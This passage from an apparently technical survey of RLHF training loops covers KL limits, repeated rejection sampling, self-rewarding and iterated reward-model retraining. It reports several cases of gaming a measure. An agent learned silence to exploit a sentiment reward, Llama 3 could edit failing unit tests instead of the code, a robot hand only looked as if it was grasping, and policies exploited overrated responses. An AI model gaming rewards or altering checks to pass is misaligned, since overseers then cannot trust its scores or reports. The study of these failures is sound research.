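All these calculations treat the original model as the standard of acceptable behaviour. Cohen and colleagues ask what a KL limit guarantees if that model only imitates people the developers trust. They study an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how those people act and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs.

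Their main theorem is that, after an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward function and the target reward. It doesn't depend on how long the policy runs after the event or on how safely the trusted people behaved.

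To prove this, Cohen and colleagues take any hypothesis about the trusted people and add an instruction to its program to maximize reward once the event has happened. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the new hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the old one. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier data can favour one over the other. When the event happens, the imitator gives reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ. A policy that switches to this behaviour therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, from the imitator.

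The policy can also copy the imitator until something new happens, which uses none of its KL budget. More training data helps very little, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

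The theorem is about an ideal imitator that no computer can run. It doesn't show that a limit of 10 nats would fail, because the added clause has to include a search procedure, which probably takes hundreds of bits. But the theorem counts divergence over the agent's whole lifetime, and a limit on the average divergence per response is much looser than a lifetime limit of the same size. An average of 1 nat per response allows 1,000 nats over a thousand responses.

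Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the agent's reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated them. Mixtral was also the reference. With an ordinary per-token penalty, the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy or failed to learn. The researchers therefore built the agent's network to keep the divergence over a whole conversation within 10 or 20 nats.

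The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the student tended to stay silent when the teacher did. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so further silence added almost no divergence. Agents limited to 20 nats stayed silent reliably, while those limited to 10 nats did so only some of the time. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

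Cohen and colleagues then compare the result with human conversation. A policy that is always silent can stay within 10 nats of a model only if that model is silent in at least one conversation in about 22,000 (e^10). They doubt that real teachers are silent even that often, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the human data but within 10 nats of Mixtral. The comparison is rough, because the 10-nat agent wasn't always silent and nobody counted such conversations in Mixtral's training data. The experiment does show that a policy can switch, with little KL divergence, to a simple pattern that the reference then continues.

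Cohen and colleagues also show that divergence per token can be misleading. When they doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, the average budget per token halved, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20 nats.

As a remedy, they propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. This is a ratio cap with M = 1, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people.

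The proposal is untested because nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator. Requests for help should become rarer with experience, but tying a policy this closely to human behaviour may lose some of the benefits of superhuman ability.

### Three jobs for one penalty

Developers use the KL term to keep updates stable, to keep outputs where the reward model is accurate, and to tie behaviour to human text. A fixed reference can serve all three purposes, but a reference that has been optimized may serve only some.

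Stability is the least demanding of the three purposes of a KL limit. A learning algorithm's estimates of how to improve the policy become unreliable if the policy moves too far in one update. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the KL term as a trust-region penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference. A recent policy works well as the reference for this purpose, however much optimization produced it. The limits used for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 serve this purpose but not the other two.

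Keeping the reward model accurate is harder. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) notes that RLHF optimizes an estimate of the reward because the true reward is unknown. The reward model's estimate is most reliable for responses like those it was trained on. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes a failure in diffusion models, which are commonly used to generate images. As training moves the model away from its pretrained version, it can produce poor outputs that get high scores.

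Whether an optimized reference still helps depends on how accurate the reward model is near it. In summarization experiments, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the round number. Both methods have the same ideal policy in each round. The schedule did better than a constant β but not as well as resets. They attribute the advantage of resets to the new reference, which keeps the policy in a region where the reward model works well. A reference that already exploits the reward model would not have this benefit.

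A moving reference loses the tie to human text. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the usual reference as a store of fluency, instruction-following and expectations about what a reasonable response looks like. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that if the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, refreshing it makes it constrain the policy less. It recommends keeping the base reference fixed and using a stronger penalty or stopping earlier, unless the algorithm is designed for a moving reference.

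*What Broke & Why* also describes a failure that a moving reference could hide. The reward rises steadily, so the run looks successful, but performance on a separate test falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The divergence from the frozen reference keeps climbing, which is a useful warning, but replacing the reference every 100 steps would reset the divergence and remove that warning.

Developers can separate these jobs by using two references. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) trains each new policy towards a distribution proportional to

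π_0(y|x)^α · π_t(y|x)^(1−α) · exp( A(x, y)/β )

where π_0 is the initial model, π_t is the current policy, and A is the response's advantage, or how much better it scores than the policy's average. The current policy keeps the update stable, and α sets how strongly the initial model pulls the policy back. At α = 0 that pull disappears. At α = 0.1 this is the 90% blend considered earlier, which limits the total tilting if the reward stays fixed. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* also combines a moving reference with a fixed one. It finds that a strong fixed penalty can slow learning, so it adjusts the penalty according to each sample's reward.

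The fixed term still ties the policy only to the model the developers choose as π_0. If that model learned from an earlier assistant's responses, a small divergence from it may keep the new policy close to the earlier assistant while giving little indication of the policy's distance from human writing.

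## Repeated rejection sampling and self-training

Rejection sampling becomes a training loop when developers repeat it on the model it has just improved. One round has four steps:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model, or check them against known answers or software tests.
3. Keep the best response to each prompt, or every correct one.
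4. Fine-tune a model on the responses kept. The result is the policy for the next round.

Developers choose which model supplies the samples and which weights the fine-tuning starts from. They usually sample from the latest policy, which *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found far more sample-efficient than sampling from the starting checkpoint every time. Their choice of starting weights varies more. Some continue from the latest policy, while others fine-tune the base model afresh on the newest samples.

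Restarting from the base model doesn't erase the effect of earlier rounds, because the training samples still reflect the selection done in those rounds. A model that matched its training data exactly would reach the same distribution whether it started from the base model or the latest checkpoint. In practice, fine-tuning is brief and covers only some prompts, so the starting weights still matter, mostly for how the model behaves on other tasks.

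### Why ReST-EM restarts

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested a loop called ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. They used 7,500 competition math problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. In each round, they drew 32 solutions per math problem or 64 per programming problem and discarded any that had a wrong final answer or failed a test. They kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. Then they fine-tuned the original base model on the remaining solutions.

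They restart each time because they expect drift from the base model to cause overfitting to the training task. They tested this on one PaLM 2 model by comparing restarting with continued training. The two gave similar scores on APPS, the training task, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that wasn't used in training.

A later comparison found a smaller difference. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) trained models to answer questions by querying a database of linked facts. One approach fine-tuned the base model on 14,082 filtered attempts by a version already trained with reinforcement learning, then applied reinforcement learning to the result. It reached about 40% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for continuing directly from the trained version. Four runs of a close variant had a standard deviation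 of 0.46 points, so the gap is weak evidence for restarting from the base model.

On MATH, Singh and colleagues' second and third rounds reached 41% and 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%. If each student exactly reproduced the distribution of the filtered samples, a second round of filtering for correctness would change nothing. A likely reason the later rounds helped is that the improved policy solves some problems that the base model almost never solved, which adds their solutions to the training data.

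Further rounds didn't always help. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, even though training restarted from the base model. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

Some experiments in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* combine the two approaches. The researchers continue training the policy from round to round and collect its best-of-32 samples. They then fine-tune the starting checkpoint on the whole collection, with extra measures against forgetting.

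### The rounds of Llama 2 and Llama 3

The best-documented early examples of such loops in large assistants come from Meta's Llama models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model, trained as new human preference data and better reward models arrived. The early versions used only rejection sampling. Later, Meta followed each rejection-sampling stage with reinforcement learning before sampling again. Meta sampled only from the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the selected responses, so the selection affected them too.

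Through version 3, Meta's developers trained each version using only samples from the previous one. The model kept improving overall, but version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The developers then included the best samples from all previous versions, which they say addressed the problem. They noticed the regression by reading outputs and published no figures for the regression or the remedy, so the evidence is anecdotal. Still, because each version started from the base model, the regression suggests that restarting can't preserve a skill if the latest policy's samples contain few good examples of it.

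The developers also had to keep adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. After RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 responses was between 1.2 and 1.3. A temperature above 1 flattens the model's probabilities, so this result is consistent with training having concentrated them on fewer responses.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each, the developers typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the previous round's best checkpoint or the best one for a particular skill, and kept the response that a reward model scored highest. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected responses, other synthetic data and small amounts of human-curated data, then applied DPO. If each round exactly reproduced best-of-10 sampling from the previous round's model, with the same reward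 model throughout, six rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,000,000 sampling from the starting model. The actual cumulative optimization is unknown because the prompts, reward models and other training data changed between rounds.

By this time, models generated most of the fine-tuning data, and the developers had to correct recurring problems in its style. They found too many emojis and exclamation marks in the early rounds, and they limited the share of responses with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize".

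The Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters improved significantly when trained on coding data from a larger model. The largest, with 405 billion, gained nothing from training on its own coding data and sometimes got worse. The developers solved this by running the code in about a million generated coding dialogues and keeping only those in which the final solution passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them when given the errors. The checks weren't fully independent, because Llama 3 also wrote the unit tests and was allowed to change a failing test instead of the code.

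### Pipelines since 2025

In more recent pipelines, reinforcement learning improves a model, and rejection sampling transfers the improvement to a fresh model. *What Broke & Why* describes this pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its developers fine-tuned on a small set of worked reasoning examples, applied reinforcement learning, used the resulting model's best outputs for a new round of fine-tuning, and applied reinforcement learning again.

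Other developers have made this a regular cycle. The developers of GLM-4.5, the forerunner of GLM-5, ran reinforcement learning on agent tasks until progress levelled off or the run reached a set number of steps. They then replaced the original fine-tuning data with the trained model's responses, fine-tuned a new model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks (*GLM-4.5*, 2025). *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports four such rounds for a model that handles images and text. Its developers started with a few low-quality reasoning examples, which they generated by prompting the base model with a small hand-annotated set. After each round, they gave the newest model more difficult prompts and added its correct answers to the next round's fine-tuning data.

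*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a recent version with several teachers. The developers use reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for different domains, and the experts then generate training examples for a single student. Rejection sampling removes examples that mix languages or contain excessively long reasoning. The student starts from the mid-training checkpoint, which predates the experts' training, and later goes through further reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes combining experts, one for agent tasks and one for alignment, but its developers instead train the student to match the experts on the student's own outputs, as DeepSeek-V4's developers did.

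These loops can replace human-written answers with model-generated ones. In the pipeline that *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes, the trained model generates new answers to the prompts in its own fine-tuning set. If the reward model scores a new answer above the reference answer, the new answer replaces it.

Some evidence suggests that models learn better from such data. Singh and colleagues compared training on one human-written solution per problem with training on one model-written solution, using about 5,000 math problems. The model-written solutions gave better results, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would already write. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) found a similar effect in open-ended writing. Fine-tuning on a model's own outputs after reinforcement learning beat standard fine-tuning by an average of 2.5 points when both used the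 same 10,000 examples. But standard fine-tuning on 100,000 examples did better.

### When the policy scores itself

A policy can also score its own responses, as DeepSeek-V4 does on tasks that no program can check. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring responses. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one out of five, three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO, which continued from the latest weights. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only high-scoring responses, as in rejection sampling, but this didn't help.

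| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length | Pairwise agreement with human rankings | Score on GSM8K (school math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After initial fine-tuning | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.27 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.29 |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.70 |

The win rate as judged by GPT-4 doubled, but the responses became 2.3 times as long. Automatic judges tend to rate longer responses higher, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. The researchers also favoured the later models in their own blind judgements on 50 prompts. Some abilities declined slightly. Besides the fall in school math, the score on a set of difficult science questions dropped from 57.51 to 53.13.

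Later studies confirmed that length is a problem. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of training without a length penalty produced responses almost three times as long as GPT-4's. Correcting for length reduced the win rate sharply, to 12%. That experiment used a separate reward model, so the problem isn't specific to self-scoring. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model's judging ability and adds a length control. Without that control, the ordinary win rate was higher but the length-corrected one was lower.

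More rounds can also make the model worse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran self-scoring for three rounds, one more than Yuan and colleagues. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the length-corrected win rate rose from 18.2% to 20.3% in the first round and 21.8% in the second, then fell to 16.9% in the third. The paper's own method, which derives rewards from the DPO-trained model's probabilities, also declined in the third round. Both methods reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the declines.

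A simple case shows how self-scoring can increase confidence without adding information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, and the current policy is also the reference. If each round reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, k rounds produce

π_k(y|x) = π_0(y|x)^((1 + 1/β)^k) / Z(x)

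At β = 1, the exponent doubles every round. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The more likely answer rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. This is useful if the model's most probable answer is usually right, but if it is wrong, each round makes the mistake more likely.

### Accuracy against variety

Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned to solve new problems. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, school math, competition math and programming. In each round, they drew 50 responses per problem and continued training from the latest weights. One loop fine-tuned on correct responses, another applied DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect responses, and a third alternated between the two methods.

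Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. With the alternating loop, Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% to 72.8% on school math. Wu and colleagues then gave the first fine-tuned version up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed but later versions had solved. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that training mostly made the model better at choosing correct answers it could already produce.

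This is reasonable evidence for the math problems but weak evidence for the common-sense questions. Those have five options each, so 64 random guesses would almost always include the right answer.

Wu and colleagues found that the loops also made Mistral-7B's responses less varied in wording, meaning and the equations used, among both correct and incorrect responses. They call the combination of higher accuracy and declining broader abilities "self-improvement reversal".

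After training on school math, Mistral-7B did worse on unfamiliar competition algebra problems under the two loops that included fine-tuning on correct answers. DPO alone improved its overall score but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems. When Wu and colleagues repeated the alternating loop on Llama 2 70B, variety fell again, but performance on the competition problems improved, so the loss of generalization may depend on the model.

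Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised the chance that at least one of K responses is correct, for every K they tried. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, but both findings can be true because a model can solve more problems while expressing its solutions in fewer ways. The comparisons also differ in their starting points, since Singh and colleagues used the base model and Wu and colleagues used one already fine-tuned on the task.

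The trade-off may also be avoidable. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary reinforcement learning reduces variety because it favours correct responses that were already likely. The paper's remedy, which changes the reward only for correct responses, improved both accuracy and variety in experiments on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

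Software settings cause some of the fastest losses of variety. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on their own outputs using vLLM, a common program for running language models. With a fixed random seed, vLLM gave every request in a batch the same random draws and repeated them in every generation. The phrases those draws favoured therefore kept appearing, and training reinforced them. When Liu and Han removed the repetition, five models drifted slowly, while three became incoherent even though their diversity scores stayed high. Wu and colleagues also used vLLM but don't list a seed among their settings, so it is unclear whether repeated draws affected their results.

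### What a correctness check leaves free

A reward model can nearly always rank one response above another, so selection can continue indefinitely. A correctness check stops selecting once every response passes, so the divergence it causes is bounded. The check also adds information that doesn't depend on which responses the policy is most likely to produce, as running the code did for Llama 3.

When a check accepts several correct answers to a problem, developers can still choose which ones to train on. *Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out post-training research on their own. In one self-training round, an agent kept only the shortest correct answer to each problem, 4,840 in all, and the model's average development score rose from 63.97 to 64.99. The check did not require short answers; the agent chose to favor them, and they may well be better.

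Such a preference accumulates as any other reward does. If a developer keeps the shortest of eight correct answers in each of three exact rounds, the result is the shortest of 512, which on average is shorter than 99.8% of the original model's correct answers. Selecting for length adds 5.2 nats if answer lengths vary almost continuously, whereas the correctness check adds at most 0.69 if the original model is right half the time. Accuracy would reach 100% after the first round, so measuring it would not reveal the later changes.

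Style and reasoning format can drift even if nobody selects for them, because imperfect student models may exaggerate whatever is common in their training data. Developers therefore add further filters. Seed1.5-VL's developers, for example, wrote rules to remove endless repetition and overlong reasoning from answers that had already passed the correctness check. Each rule limits one habit that developers have noticed, but also adds another preference to the selection.

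Filtering also changes which problems the model learns from. When Meta kept only code that an earlier Llama 3 model had rated as both correct and well written, it lost many of the hardest prompts, and Llama 3's benchmark scores fell. Meta recovered by revising responses to the difficult prompts until those responses passed the filter.

A correct final answer can also rest on faulty reasoning. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found many more such cases when they showed the model the right answer and asked it to produce a solution. Llama 3's developers trained reward models to judge each step and remove faulty solutions, so selection again depended on a learned score.

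## Iterated RLHF with retrained reward models

In iterated RLHF, which some papers call online RLHF, developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model with them, and then optimize a policy against the new reward model. Optimization pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the next batch of comparisons tends to include those responses, and raters can mark them down.

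Suppose the first comparisons cover answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer answer is usually better. The reward model learns to favour length, and the policy trained on it starts writing 900-word answers. The comparisons include no answers that long, so they provide no evidence against the high scores the reward model gives them. In the next round, raters compare the 900-word answers with shorter ones and mostly choose the shorter. A reward model retrained with these new comparisons can learn that extra length stops helping.

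### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested this loop on a 52-billion-parameter assistant. A 2020 summarization project, listed in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), had already retrained a reward model on new outputs, but Bai, Jones and colleagues explained the problem clearly and ran a controlled test of the remedy.

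Bai and colleagues found the problem by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed fairly well for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. They blamed a shortage of data on high-scoring responses.

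To fix this, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated this roughly once a week. As in the self-training loops that restart from a base model, they trained a new policy each round instead of continuing to train the last one. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's outputs, which would make the new data less varied, so they showed crowdworkers responses from several snapshots taken from different rounds and stages of training.

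Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained only on the original data, but the new assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two runs with identical settings and equally large datasets. One used about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from rejection sampling and 15,000 from the iterated loop. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the kind of responses people had compared contributed to the gain, not only the number of comparisons.

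The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on the early responses, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from the iterated RLHF loop. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so later rounds of training have to rely on finer distinctions.

### The curve of a single round

Later the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) systematically measured how much a policy gains before overoptimization sets in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's reward.

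Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With a and b as fitted constants, the gain in gold reward is

best-of-n:  R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also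 fits methods such as DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

They also used the formula to predict what iteration would do. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the constants stay the same and the distances add, the total gain is

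R = k · (d/k) · (a − b·ln(d/k)) = d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Iteration therefore adds b·d·ln k to the gold reward. The gold reward peaks k times as far from the initial policy, so four rounds could reach 16 times the KL divergence of one round before it began to fall. This assumes that distances add, as in the earlier normal example, where every round pushed in the same direction.

Iteration helps only through b, which Gao and colleagues associate with responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. It doesn't reduce the loss they associate with a, which comes from selecting for noise in the proxy as well as real quality. The prediction must also fail at some point, because it implies that a policy could gain any amount over a fixed distance if developers divided that distance into enough rounds. Gao and colleagues left testing several rounds to later work.

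The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in gold reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, divergence beyond about 7.6 nats can't raise this bound. With a thousand times as much data the figure is 14.5 nats, and the largest possible gain is only 38% higher. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

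This result may be less discouraging for iterated RLHF, where developers try to fix a reward model by collecting more comparisons. The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about their rewards, and that one response's reward gives no information about another's. In iterated RLHF, earlier labels have already improved the policy that generates the next pairs, so a new batch may be more useful than the same number of extra comparisons on the original model's responses, as it was in Bai and colleagues' controlled test.

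### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues had left for later work. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for the raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

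They varied three parts of the loop:

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest batch, a fixed-size sample from all batches, or all batches pooled | Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward function | Latest reward model, the mean or minimum score of all reward models so far, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters; with 160 million, the mean and minimum came close to pooling the data |
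| Starting policy in each round | The original supervised model, the latest policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and final weights | The supervised model was the most robust |

When the data were pooled and the policy restarted from the supervised model, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. The gold reward at a given divergence also rose, but most methods gained little after the third round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, every method of combining the data avoided this collapse when the policy restarted from the supervised model. The KL penalty contributed little to this, because its coefficient was 0.0001 and a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02.

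Some overoptimization remained under every design, and part of it was not visible in average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round.

By the fourth round, pooling the data from all rounds provides four times as much data as the latest batch, and Wolf and colleagues link pooling's success to this larger amount. But training on the latest batch alone also prevented the collapse, even though the amount of data stayed the same in every round, so collecting data from the current policy must have helped too.

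The results on the starting policy are the most relevant to cumulative drift. When each round continued from the latest policy, the KL penalty was relative to that policy, and divergence from the supervised model built up. These runs overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that sampled the preference data in the same way but restarted from the supervised model kept improving.

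Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy. Once a policy almost always gives the same kind of response, it rarely samples a better one, so even an accurate reward model has little to reinforce. Fixing the reward model therefore doesn't necessarily fix a policy that an earlier version damaged. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average but didn't recover the most overoptimized seeds.

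Restarting the policy each round removes more of the earlier selection in iterated RLHF than in rejection sampling, because the previous policy's responses train only the reward model and not the new policy. But each round then has to repeat the earlier rounds' progress, which limits how far optimization can go.

### When retraining doesn't correct the error

Iterated RLHF is not guaranteed to converge. If it did, it would reach a reward model that stays the same after developers optimize a policy against it and retrain it on that policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to such a model, but the theorem applies only when small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition because a slightly different reward can make a very different policy optimal.

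Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the loop can also reinforce its own errors. The policy determines which responses the next reward model learns from, but ordinary training doesn't account for this influence and reinforces responses that the current reward model overrates. They derive the term that ordinary training omits, which measures how training the reward model on a response would change its later scores. Including this term lowers the value of overrated responses, because retraining would correct their inflated scores.

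In one simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the point's true value depended on its distance from a target. The ordinary loop approached the target and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The reward model trained on only the 50 most recent samples, so it could forget what it had learned about other parts of the space. Such failures were most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and using a larger one helped substantially.

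Gauthier and colleagues then ran 500 rounds with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing the best of eight responses each time. A frozen Llama model of the same size supplied the preferences. On 817 test questions, an AI judge preferred the corrected version to the ordinary one in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But that correction selected responses using the true preferences, which developers wouldn't have. A practical approximation won 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and nearly half the questions were ties. The comparison shows that the correction helped, but not that the ordinary loop had made the language model worse than it was at the start.

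### From a gold model to real raters

The gold model in these simulations both labels the training data and grades the final policy, so any mistake it makes counts as correct. Human raters' labels, however, can differ from what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

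The earlier analysis of repeated errors makes the difference clearer. Write the reward model's score in round j as

g + s + u_j

where g is what people want, s is an error that raters make in every round, and u_j is the reward model's own error. New labels can reduce u_j, but they contain s, so retraining reproduces it. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, s is zero by construction. With real raters, a shrinking gap between the reward model and new labels shows only that the model predicts the raters better. If developers respond by optimizing harder, the policy also moves further towards anything the raters wrongly favour. A fixed gold model also can't be swayed by the policy, whereas people's preferences may change as they use these systems.

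Early on, Bai and colleagues found that their policies gave exaggerated responses to almost any sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two responses, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but rarely what a thoughtful answer would look like. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have provided examples of such answers. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

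Raters may also reward an unwanted trait without noticing it, if better answers tend to have that trait. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that iterated RLHF couldn't fully resolve this problem without lowering the quality of responses.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides some evidence from many successive versions of a deployed conversational model. Reward models predicted that new versions would beat the previous ones in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, but human evaluators preferred them in only 50.2% to 52.5%. The predicted advantage over an even split was therefore several times the real one. Progress still accumulated, and the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

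Version 12 was worse, and its developers concluded that it had overfitted a reward model trained on user traffic, because that model's scores diverged sharply from those of a reward model trained on internal traffic. The comparison is much like Bai and colleagues' test with split data. It can reveal errors that differ between reward models, but not a preference that both groups of raters share.

The small simulations may not predict the behaviour of much larger policies. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount, which Wolf and colleagues cite in support of using a small one. But two sizes are little evidence to extrapolate from, and Gao and colleagues expect that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward. More encouragingly, larger reward models reduced overoptimization in all three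 sets of experiments.

Collecting new human comparisons in every round is slow and expensive, which may weaken the loop before any of these limits does. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) says this is usually not feasible for open-source groups, and instead uses a preference model trained on existing public datasets to label new responses. This keeps the training data close to the current policy. But if the preference model stays frozen, its labels can't correct its own mistakes, and a reward model retrained on those labels will learn the mistakes more accurately with every round.

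## Resetting the reference during reinforcement learning

Partway through a reinforcement learning run, developers can reset the reference to the current policy and continue training. This begins a new round without collecting preferences, retraining a reward model or restarting the policy.

### Iterative GRPO

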